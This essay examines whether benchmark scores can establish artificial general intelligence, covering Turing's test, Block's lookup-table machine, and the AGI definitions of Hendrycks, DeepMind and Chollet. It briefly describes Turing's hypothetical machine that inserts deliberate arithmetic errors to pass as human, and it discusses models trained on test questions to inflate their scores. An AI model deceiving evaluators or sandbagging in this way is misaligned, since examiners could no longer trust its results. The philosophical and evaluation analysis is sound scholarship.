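# Can test scores alone show that a machine has general intelligence?

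## The question and the ideas it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI with the breadth of cognitive ability that people have. Several definitions count a system as AGI if it does well enough on a test battery, which is a set of tests that each measure a different ability and whose scores people read together. An objection from the 1950s, applied to AGI only much later, is that a machine that only looked up stored answers could get the same scores, and looking up answers does not seem to be intelligence. Whether the objection succeeds depends a good deal on what people want the scores to show.

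Suppose two systems take a test that asks for sums of two five-digit numbers. One adds the digits column by column from the right, carrying where it has to. The other uses a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each possible input with its answer. There are about 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, so the whole list would fit on an ordinary hard disk. Both systems get full marks, however many questions the examiner asks. The scores show that both give correct sums in this range, but not which of them is adding. Six-digit numbers would expose the difference, because the column procedure still works and the list has no entries for them. But whoever built the list could extend it to six digits, using roughly a hundred times the storage, and the scores would again fail to distinguish the two systems.

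Nobody would call a column-adder generally intelligent, but the example matters because we can imagine the same two routes to a right answer for any test with a finite number of possible questions, including a typed conversation of limited length.

### Turing's test and the dictionary objection

The mathematician Alan Turing chose conversation as the test. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, starts from a parlour game in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. He meant this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". In the version most people now have in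 mind, the judge has to tell the machine from the person.

The paper also predicts that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Many later writers took these figures as the pass mark. Graham Oppy and David Dowe, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, treat them as adjustable settings of the test, and the settings matter. A program called PC Therapist fooled half its judges in 1991, but the trial was too small to show much about how an average interrogator would do. A current language model, however, passed a test run in Finland and reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), for which the researchers had registered the pass criterion beforehand. Judges gave final verdicts in 36 games and were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3.

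Turing offered success in the game as a sufficient condition for thinking, not a necessary one. He conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very unlike what a person does, and that such a machine could fail. He thought this objection would not matter if a machine could play the game well. In a 2004 introduction to the paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland makes a comparison with breathing. Anyone who breathes unaided is alive, but a person can be alive without breathing unaided. Oppy and Dowe add the case of a machine that refuses to lie on moral grounds, which would fail if the judge asked whether it was a machine.

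Turing also considered answers learned by rote. Examiners already play the game without the second player, he wrote, when they hold an oral examination to find out whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet, and the candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the candidate replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. A recording of someone reading a sonnet could not keep giving answers like these, and Turing expected that even a sceptic would hesitate to apply the phrase "an easy contrivance" to a machine that could.

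In 1956 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, wrote that one could in principle design a machine with a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses to every possible input. Such a machine, in the passage Copeland quotes, "merely looks up in a 'dictionary' the appropriate response". It would satisfy what they called Turing's definition of thinking without thinking in the ordinary sense. They count the past history as part of the input, so each response depends on everything the examiner has typed so far, and follow-up questions would not expose the machine.

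Copeland answers that Turing never gave a definition of thinking. In a 1952 BBC broadcast, which *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes at more length, Turing said he did not want to give one, and that if he had to he could say little more than that thinking was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". A definition has to hold in every conceivable case. If "bachelor" means an unmarried man of marriageable age, then such a man is a bachelor in any possible world. A criterion only has to work in the world we live in, where nobody can store the dictionary or search it in a reasonable time. When the mathematician Max Newman remarked in the same broadcast that a program is no solution if it needs thousands of millions of years to run, Turing agreed that time was the real technical difficulty.

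This reading of Turing seems right, but it means the test depends on a fact about storage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ruling out the dictionary still leaves other possible ways of producing sensible talk without intelligence.

### Behaviourism, psychologism and two distinctions

Behaviourism about intelligence is the view that being intelligent is nothing more than being able to behave in certain ways. It belongs to a family of views associated with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on behaviourism explains that, on these views, to say that someone has a belief is to say what that person might do in various situations, not to report an inner state. A behaviourist about addition would say that both systems in the opening case can add five-digit numbers and there is no further fact about which one "really" can.

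The philosopher Ned Block named the opposing view psychologism in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. In Block's strong version, two systems could respond identically to all actual and possible inputs, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all. His example, which builds on the 1956 dictionary, is an imagined device that converses by searching a stored list of all sensible conversations. Psychologism requires only that some ways of producing the behaviour disqualify it from counting as intelligent, so a mind need not work as ours does.

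Block strengthens behaviourism before arguing against it. The crudest version defines intelligence as passing the test, so the test could never be wrong. It also makes intelligence depend on how alert the judge is, and judges can be gullible. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that picked out key words and turned the user's sentences into a psychiatrist's questions. It was convincing enough that his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore drops the judge and requires only that the responses be sensible, whatever the other party types.

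A further repair concerns people who could do well and do not. Imagine a bright conscript who would rather stay out of the army and gives wrong answers on its aptitude test. A disposition is what a system would in fact do in given circumstances, and the conscript is disposed to fail. A capacity is what a system is able to do if its internal state, such as its motivation, allowed, and the conscript has the capacity to pass. Block accordingly has the behaviourist define conversational intelligence as a capacity to respond sensibly, so that people who feign stupidity, or who are paralysed, still count as intelligent. Turing had already described a machine that plays dumb. Asked to do arithmetic in the imitation game, it would put in deliberate mistakes, since perfect accuracy would give it away. (One of the paper's specimen answers, given after a pause of thirty seconds, puts 34957 plus 70764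 at 105621. The correct sum is 105721.)

The distinction matters more for low scores than for high ones. A low score may come from lack of ability or lack of motive, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. A high score is harder to explain away. An incompetent person who badly wants to seem competent still gets the sums wrong, and Block grants that no combination of wishes and beliefs without intelligence seems able to produce sensible answers to arbitrary questions. He uses stored answers to get around that difficulty.

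Whether such a store could exist depends on the kind of possibility meant. Something is logically possible if it is free of contradiction, and physically possible if the laws of nature permit it. The list of five-digit sums is possible in both senses. A list of all sums of two fifty-digit numbers is logically possible, but nobody will ever have one, because it would need nearly 10^100 entries and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Which kind of possibility matters depends on the claim being challenged. The claim that intelligence simply is the capacity to respond sensibly is about a concept, and Block holds that one logically possible counterexample refutes it, however absurd its size. But a machine that nobody can build is a weak objection to the claim that sensible responses are a good sign of intelligence in machines people can actually build.

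### Three questions and three standards

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: what intelligence is, what counts as good evidence of it, and what we need to know to predict what a system will do.

A test can be good evidence of intelligence even if intelligence does not consist in passing it, just as breathing is excellent evidence of being alive though being alive does not consist in breathing. Someone can therefore reject behaviourism outright and still trust a well-made test. Readers have found support in Turing for both behaviourism and the view that a test provides evidence. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, distinguishes a behaviourist reading, on which there is nothing more to thinking than behaving as if one thinks, from an inductive reading, due to the philosopher James Moor, on which success in the game is evidence about the machine's likeness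 to a thinking human brain. Moor's reading concerns only evidence and, unlike the behaviourist one, leaves open what thinking is.

Test scores are enough to predict a system's performance in some cases but not in others. If both adding systems get full marks on five-digit sums, we can expect both to get the next five-digit sum right, whether or not we call them intelligent. For six-digit sums, our forecasts for the two systems differ, and the score doesn't help predict how either will do. We need to know where the list used by one system ends, and whether the procedure used by the other still carries correctly past the fifth column. Someone deciding whether to rely on a system or guard against it will often care more about these predictions than about the word "intelligent".

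People also use the word "certify" loosely when they talk about tests. To certify a claim about a system is to establish it well enough that others may act on it, and people apply at least three standards. The strictest is logical proof, under which a score certifies intelligence only if no conceivable system could get that score without being intelligent. One coherent description of an unintelligent machine that passes is therefore enough to show that the score doesn't meet this standard.

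A more modest standard is a small, stated chance of error. Someone guessing at random on twenty questions with four options each would get them all right about once in a trillion attempts, so a perfect score all but excludes guessing. It does not exclude a stolen answer key, with which anyone would pass every time. A chance of error is always relative to some other way of passing, and whoever states the chance ought to say which. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber applies this standard to Turing's test in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2008). He takes seriously the philosophers' argument that passing is not logically sufficient for intelligence, but also the sense that refusing to call a machine intelligent after it had passed a full test would be "a sign of nothing but our orneriness". In computer science, an interactive proof is a procedure in which a questioner becomes nearly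 certain of a claim by asking questions chosen partly at random.

The number of games also matters. The Finnish result in *Cultural Competence in Context* is an identification ratio of 0.03, which is the share of right verdicts minus the share of wrong ones. With only 36 games, the usual 95 per cent margin is about 0.33 either way. The top of that range, 0.36, is just under the 0.40 that corresponds to Turing's 70 per cent in a game where every judge must decide. The result is therefore relevant to Turing's figure, but 36 games are too few to show that judges in general can do no better than chance.

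The remaining standard is the best available explanation, which is how people reason about most things. One accepts the explanation that best accounts for the score, given everything else one knows about the system, until a better one turns up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Moor's example of a machine that passes Turing's test but is then found to have been run by a person using remote control. The transcript is the same, but it is no longer evidence about the machine. Under this standard, knowledge of how a system works counts alongside the score. The drawback is that the verdict comes with no agreed number, and two careful people may weigh the same facts differently.

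### Five positions

Those who define general intelligence by test scores hold that any machine with high enough scores on a broad set of tests has it. Block holds that inner workings matter, because a machine could always behave like an intelligent being without having any intelligence. Shieber replies that a long test with randomly chosen questions rules out a machine that only looks up stored answers, since no physically possible machine could store them all. A related proposal treats intelligence as compression, meaning the ability to store or reproduce many correct answers using far fewer bits than a list of them would take. Moor treats behaviour as evidence of intelligence. This evidence is sometimes very strong, but other knowledge about the system can overturn it.

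## Definitions of AGI by test score

People who define AGI by test scores want claims about it to be checkable. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the release of the company's GPT-6 Astra model as the beginning of "the AGI era". NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then announced that AGI had arrived. As the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, so anyone who disagreed had nothing to check.

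Psychologists cannot observe intelligence directly in people either, so they give many different tests and study the pattern of scores. A definition by test score applies this method to machines. Under this approach, if a machine matches educated adults on every ability that psychologists have learned to separate, anyone who still denies that it has general intelligence should be able to say what it lacks.

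*a bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model that made a change exactly as its user had asked and then, when asked whether the change was a good idea, replied that it certainly wasn't. The post compares this to a hairdresser who gives you the cut you wanted and then tells you it looks awful. Its writer thinks models lack something most people have, but admits it is hard to say what. Yet an examiner could turn this example into a test by asking a model for a series of bad changes and counting how often it objects before making them. Defenders of tests can likewise offer to add a test for any missing ability a critic names.

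### The ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count a system as AGI if it matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its cognitive skills. This standard is higher than it sounds, because a full score requires mastery of every area on the list, which most people with a degree lack. The researchers leave out physical skills and do not claim to predict economic effects. They also reject the definition that OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly used, an AI that can earn $100 billion in profit, because the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

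Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of skills from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed over a century through factor analysis. Researchers give many tests to many people, look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly, and infer a shared ability behind each group. The theory has a single general factor at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces how the machine version was derived from this theory. One standard list has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues drop six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and build their ten from the rest.

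Each of the ten abilities counts for 10 per cent of the AGI Score, and 100 per cent means AGI. The authors chose equal weights to favour breadth and accept that other weights would be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of AGI, rates this one highly for breadth because psychologists fixed the list in advance. A developer therefore cannot drop the abilities a system lacks and declare success on the rest. The comparison also finds that the definition does not require skills to transfer to novel conditions and leaves open whether a system can qualify if it performs only when prompted.

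On-the-spot reasoning, the ability to solve new problems that habit and learned routines alone cannot solve, shows how the points add up. Its 10 points are divided among deduction (2), induction (4), theory of mind, which is working out what other people believe (2), planning (1) and adaptation (1). The induction test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker has to find the rule behind a grid of figures and supply the missing one. There are two private sets of puzzles, each with a drawn version and a verbal version. Each version is worth up to 2 points, based on the system's percentile against a human population, averaged over the two sets. The system gets no points below the 50th percentile, 1 point from the 50th up to the 90th, and 2 points from the 90th. For adaptation, the system sorts cards by a rule it hasn't been told, learns only whether each choice was right,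 and has to notice when the rule changes. It gets the point if it makes fewer than 15 errors. GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 points for induction, none for adaptation and 7 of 10 for the whole ability.

These are the scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, in percentage points:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
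| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a paragraph | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add an item to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
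| Visual processing | Find what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58. Neither total should count for much without the rows above it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system scoring 90 per cent overall but zero for long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. They also let anyone grade by hand, so two careful graders may reach different totals.

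The score of 57 is for a model from 2025, and newer scores are hard to find. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still used figures from the 2025 table. GPT-6 Astra has impressive results on separate benchmarks, including 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, but the AGI Society found that nobody had tested it directly on several of the other dimensions that researchers have proposed. There are only forecasts of further progress. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, expect ordinary research and engineering to close most of the remaining gap. Adam Khoja, also a co-author of the definition, gives a 50 per cent chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80 per cent chance by the end of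 2030. In a later note to the essay, he added that newer models had strengthened this view.

### Memorised answers and workarounds

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that companies sometimes train models on test questions or close variants of them. To address this contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, they propose rephrasing the questions or asking similar but different ones. Many of their pass marks depend on such checks. A system earns the point for a top grade in the Advanced Placement chemistry exam, which American school pupils take, only if it also passes "memorization and robustness checks". The same condition applies to a score above 95 per cent on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. They also define each ability by a task rather than a fixed dataset, so that examiners can use the best tests available at the time. They usually treat a good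 score on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient, although for several abilities they accept one as sufficient once the checks are done.

Such checks can catch a system that has memorised part of a test, but they do less against one that has memorised all of it. One of the arithmetic points is for calculations with numbers of up to five digits, with tools turned off. The lookup table of five-digit sums would answer every addition question in this part of the test. Rephrasing a question would not expose the table, because the two numbers stay the same, and neither would choosing new numbers, because the table includes every pair. Longer numbers would expose it, but the specification stops at five digits.

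Hendrycks and colleagues spend more time on "capability contortions", where a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. A language model has a context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once. Developers have made these windows so long that a model can reread a whole codebase or a long conversation where a person would remember it. Models also make up facts, and developers reduce this by having the model search the internet or a database before it answers. Both methods help users, but Hendrycks and colleagues give neither any credit as memory.

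They enforce this through the conditions of the test. A test of long-term storage has to take place in a new session, separate from the one in which the system received the information, with search and other external tools off. The system might meet several fictional people and, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, have to say which of them is the botanist. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero on storage. For the accuracy of retrieval, a system must make up answers to fewer than 5 per cent of a set of short factual questions, again without search, and neither model earned any of the 4 points. (Current affairs, worth a single point, is an exception: there the examiner leaves search on.)

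A behaviourist can accept most of this. Recalling a name in a new session is a behaviour, and a model that can only reread the old session doesn't show it. But the choice of test conditions also depends on how the system produces its answers. Suppose a model writes notes to a file in the first session, reads them in the second and names the botanist correctly. Whether it passes depends on whether the file counts as an external tool or as part of the system's memory. Its answer is the same either way, so the examiner has to know how the system works. The paper also proposes a mechanism for proper long-term memory, a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights (the numbers set by training) as new experience comes in.

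They do have one reason for caring about mechanism that does not depend on a theory of what memory really is. Rereading takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. As with the list of five-digit sums, someone who knows about the workaround can predict failures that could not be predicted from the score alone. This seems a better argument than their other one, that a contortion is not "genuine cognitive breadth". If note-taking worked as well as retrained weights on tasks of every length, it is not clear why a machine that relied on notes should count as less intelligent. Both arguments, though, require giving up the idea that all ways of reaching a right answer are equally good.

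### DeepMind's comparison with a human sample

In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed a scale of levels for AGI. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, a "competent" AGI on this scale does better than half of skilled people over a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an "expert" one does better than 90 per cent of them. A second framework from the company uses a different comparison group and method. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. They add problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several of the basic faculties. They leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they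 still want examiners to measure it.

Burnell and colleagues propose a more direct comparison with people than Hendrycks and colleagues, whose definition uses fixed scores on existing datasets for many of its pass marks. They want a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education to do the same tasks as the machine, with the same instructions and tools. For each of ten faculties, they would then calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. A system below the median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some ordinary work. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability. They have not yet scored a real system, and the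 profiles they publish are hypothetical. They also find large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

They are stricter about contamination. They ask for held-out tests, which examiners keep secret from the system and its developers until the system takes them, and for an independent party to audit the tasks and results. They argue that if a system has already seen the solutions to particular questions, or even the strategies for solving them, doing well on those questions is weak evidence of general intelligence. They also want each faculty tested in several formats, because quirks of a format can raise or lower scores. They consider existing benchmarks insufficient because many good ones are fully public.

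Burnell and colleagues say their list concerns what a system can do, not how it does it. They apply this consistently to memory. People have separate short-term and long-term stores, but a machine may not, so Burnell and colleagues ask only how well a system keeps track of information over time. They would presumably give the model with the notes file full credit.

Search is harder for them to deal with. If a system looks up historical events online, they write, a test of its knowledge of history measures only its ability to search. Yet they think it is becoming impractical to separate a model from its tools, so they prefer to test the whole system and give people the same tools. This makes the comparison fair, but the test now measures how well a person or a machine answers history questions with a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues turn search off, so they can still measure recall,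 but their results describe a system that few people use.

In an appendix, Burnell and colleagues also depart from their neutrality about mechanism. They define reasoning as drawing valid conclusions by applying logical principles or making inferences, and add that automatic pattern matching would not typically count. But if two systems reach the same valid conclusions, and only one does so by pattern matching, a framework that ignores how systems work gives no grounds for treating them differently. Burnell and colleagues could defend the remark as a prediction that pattern matching should fail on unfamiliar problems, and that varied, held-out tasks should reveal those failures. The exclusion would then be a matter of test design, and would hold only as long as the prediction was correct.

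### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defines intelligence in a way meant to exclude stored answers. He argues that developers can make a system skilled at almost any task, either by building in the solution or by supplying enough training data. A high score may therefore reflect the developers' intelligence or the size of their dataset. He wants to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and what it has experienced.

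The formal version uses algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Take the shortest program that solves a given task to the required standard. Part of that program may already be present in the system at the start, and this share is the system's priors, P. The system takes in further relevant information as it practises, and this is its experience, E. Finally there is the generalisation difficulty, GD, the share of the program that one still could not work out from the system's starting state together with the best short solution to the practice examples. For learning one task by one course of practice, a system that reaches the required standard earns

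GD / (P + E).

A system's intelligence is a weighted average of this quantity over possible courses of practice and all the tasks in a chosen range. It scores well if it starts with little and learns to do far more than its practice examples cover.

The lookup table for five-digit sums gets the lowest possible score on this measure, zero, however many sums it gets right. Its builder put in every answer, leaving nothing to work out, so GD is zero. The column-adder also scores zero, because its programmer gave it the whole procedure. Chollet's formula distinguishes systems that acquire a skill from systems that are built with it, while the old objection to Turing's test distinguishes calculating an answer from looking it up.

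The formula also needs information that no test score contains. Finding P for a language model requires knowing what was in its training data, which companies seldom publish in full. The formula uses the length of a shortest program, which nobody can calculate exactly in the general case. For practical use, Chollet made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and some puzzles are kept secret.

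In ARC, then, the novelty of the puzzles serves the same purpose as P and E in the formula. This is reasonable as long as the puzzles are new to the system. A developer who generated many similar puzzles and trained a model on them could raise its score without making it a more efficient learner. According to the AGI Society, ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the tests, cautions that even a near-perfect score on the latest version would not prove AGI.

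### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe described a program of about 960 lines that took IQ tests. It had routines for common types of question, such as finding the next number in a series. It scored near the human average on some tests and well below it on others. Nobody would call it about as intelligent as an average person, since it could not follow a story or hold a conversation.

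Yet we would have learned a good deal from the same score in a person. An IQ test samples only a few abilities, but psychologists can draw wider conclusions from it because abilities tend to be correlated in people. Someone who is good at number series is more likely than average to be good at understanding a difficult text. We know this from testing people, and it need not hold for a program. The same worry applies to the CHC theory, because researchers identified its abilities through factor analysis, using scores that rise and fall together in a human population.

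Hendrycks and colleagues concede that tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict how people do on other cognitive tests but may not do so for AI systems. This is another reason they weight all ten abilities equally. They treat Raven's puzzles as a direct measure of abstract induction, not as a strong sign of overall intelligence. This is a good answer to Sanghi and Dowe's program, because a test battery that measures each ability separately has less need to infer one from another. A program that could only solve number series would score zero on speech, pictures and long-term memory.

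Test scores do correlate across AI models, as Ilić and Gignac (2024) found with 591 language models and 12 tests. But Hendrycks and colleagues cite this work as evidence of a link between models' abilities and the amount of computing used to train them, and such a link is weak evidence about an ability that extra computing does not improve. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and a zero for long-term memory storage, a combination that would suggest a brain injury in a person. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that the debate about general intelligence in machines has drawn little on research into human testing, which already had its own definition of general intelligence.

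An examiner who tests many abilities still has to infer each one from a limited set of answers. Some answers about one short story have to show that a system remembers stories, and some Raven's puzzles have to show that it can find rules. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) separates several uses of a single score. A score can describe how a system did on these questions, stand for an underlying capacity, predict performance elsewhere or guide a decision, and evidence that it does one of these is not evidence that it does the others. The paper cites a study in which researchers ranked language models by their scores on human psychological tests and again by their behaviour on matching practical tasks. The rankings disagreed, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. The tests kept their wording but did not measure in the models what they were meant to measure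 in people. Sexism and racism are attitudes, however, so the result may not carry over to tests of ability.

Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, traces the problem with relying on test scores to Turing's decision to replace the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game, which counted behaviour as evidence but not internal processes. Later benchmarks followed the same rule. This did little harm while claims were modest. IBM's researchers, for example, called Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, only a chess-playing machine. But language models can take tests in almost every subject, and people began to read the combined results as evidence of general understanding and reasoning. Konigsberg argues that harder or cleaner benchmarks cannot fix this, because they would still record only whether the outputs were right.

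Turing had answered a similar objection by pointing out that we cannot inspect other people's inner states either. Konigsberg thinks the two cases differ. When a person reports pain, we also know that the person has a nervous system, grew up among people and shares our evolutionary history. With a machine we have only the behaviour. The same reasoning applies to examinations. A teacher who marks a perfect chemistry paper knows that no pupil can have memorised a hundred thousand past questions with their answers. A language model might have, which makes the same mark weaker evidence.

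Konigsberg proposes following psychology, which from the late 1950s moved beyond observable behaviour and began to propose and test theories of internal processing. The main example is an experiment that Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler published in 1971. They showed people two drawings of block figures and asked whether both were the same object seen from different angles. The time people took to answer rose by about one second for every 60 degrees between the figures, which suggested that they were turning an image in their minds at a steady rate.

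The experiment is a good one, but it supports only part of Konigsberg's argument, because response times are behaviour too. Shepard and Metzler learned about an internal process without looking inside anyone's head, because they recorded more than whether each answer was right. That is a reason to distrust a bare score, which leaves out the timing and the pattern of errors, and also to think we could learn something about process from better behavioural tests. Konigsberg accepts that behaviour remains indispensable. The history also does not quite fit Hendrycks and colleagues, who refuse credit for right answers that come from rereading or search.

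The test designers can also reply that they claim less than their critics suppose. Burnell and colleagues expect some features of human thinking to be irrelevant to machines, and they describe their list of faculties as a starting point. They say that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance, and that anyone who deploys a system should also test it on the actual work. On this view, a profile of scores shows that a system can do certain things under certain conditions. Whether it also shows general intelligence depends on how far those abilities carry over to tasks outside the test, which the designers can investigate with more tests.

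For now, definitions of AGI by test score rely mainly on held-out questions to guard against stored answers. These questions work because the examiner knows something that the system's builders did not know when they built it. A machine that already stored a sensible answer to everything an examiner could ask would still pass.

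## The case that inner workings matter: Block's conversation machine

Block improved the behaviourist's definition of intelligence, then imagined a machine with a stored answer to everything to refute it. On the improved definition, conversational intelligence is the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

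Besides dropping the judge, Block lets the behaviourist assume that someone can say which replies are sensible without using mental words such as "understand". He doubts that anyone can, and many critics of behaviourism make this their main objection. He grants the assumption so that his own argument doesn't depend on that objection.

### Why the older objections fail

In the 1950s the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that behaviour alone can't define a desire, because how people act on a desire depends on their other mental states. A behaviourist might say that wanting an ice cream is a disposition to take one when somebody offers it. But people who want an ice cream will take it only if they believe that it is one and don't mind owing a favour for it.

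Hilary Putnam added the example of perfect actors. He imagined a community of "super-super-spartans" who feel pain but have no disposition to show it, and one can also imagine people who feel no pain but fake it perfectly. Paralysed people are a simpler counterexample, since they can be in pain without being disposed to wince or cry out.

Block thinks these objections succeed against behaviourism about pain, belief and desire, but not against the improved definition of intelligence. People who are paralysed, or who don't want to answer sensibly, still have the capacity to do so. Someone who feels no pain can groan convincingly, but it seems that nobody without intelligence could fake sensible answers just by wanting to. So the older objections don't rule out that this capacity is sufficient for intelligence. To refute the definition, Block needs an example of something that can give sensible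 answers without having a mind.

### How the machine works

Block limits the conversation to one hour. A person can type only so many characters in that time, on a keyboard with a finite number of keys, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A large and clever team goes through all of them and keeps those in which the second party's contributions make sense, which can include nonsense if the judge asks for it. To make the replies convincing, the team writes them all in the character of one person. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has asked her to answer silly questions on a teletype.

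The machine consists of this list and a simple search routine. When the judge types a remark, A, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge then types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C in that order, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is up.

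In a variant, the team arranges the material as a tree. At the top are all the opening remarks the judge could make. Under each one the team writes a single reply, under that reply every remark the judge could make next, and so on. A conversation is a path from the top of the tree to the bottom. Block gives an example in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, where the aunt is renamed Bubbles. The judge types "Explain general relativity", and the stored reply is "Ask my nephew, he's the professor". The judge then types a row of x's and y's, and the machine answers, as Bubbles, that her nephew had warned her about weird messages.

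Suppose the judge now asks what the first question was. The team would have written something like "Relativity, dear" for this path, and something about roses for a path that began with a remark about roses. The judge thinks a woman is remembering how the conversation started, but the machine keeps track only of its place in the tree.

The team doesn't have to guess which subjects a judge will bring up, because it goes through every possible string. Block explained this on a web forum, under the name NedBlock (2010). Some strings describe a laser, and others describe a similar device that would break the laws of physics.

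Block thinks this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it shows belongs to the people who wrote its replies. He compares it with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible answers when a sensible person is at the other end. The radio has no capacity to answer by itself, because that person has to hear the question first. The machine does have that capacity, because its replies were all written before the test began, so it satisfies the definition.

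Block answers the objection that, by this reasoning, no computer could have intelligence of its own, because people design them all. He says it depends on what the designers put in. If they give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it then shows is its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents had a lot to do with it. But if the conversation machine makes a clever pun, someone on the team thought of that pun for that point in the conversation.

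Block also extends the argument beyond typing. An intelligent being could have eyes that work like a film camera and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible pictures is finite, and so is the number of sequences of them in an hour or a lifetime. If the other senses have similarly limited resolution, a team could in principle store a response to everything that might ever happen to a robot. This matters for definitions of AGI based on test scores, because adding pictures, speech and film to a test battery makes the necessary table of responses much bigger, but still finite.

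### The size of the store

The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them also make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, so there would be (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree needs only one reply to each remark, so if the judge types half of the sentences, it has about 10^750 complete paths, which is still far too many to store.

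Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, got a much larger number in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). He allows the judge up to 500 characters at a time, made up mostly of common words, and estimates that there are about 10^367 possible remarks. With fifty exchanges in the hour, that gives roughly 10^18,350 places in the tree. (The paper has 10^17,500, which looks like a slip, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) The replies would also need timings, because Aunt Bertha should take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. If the machine answered both at the same speed, the judge could tell it wasn't human.

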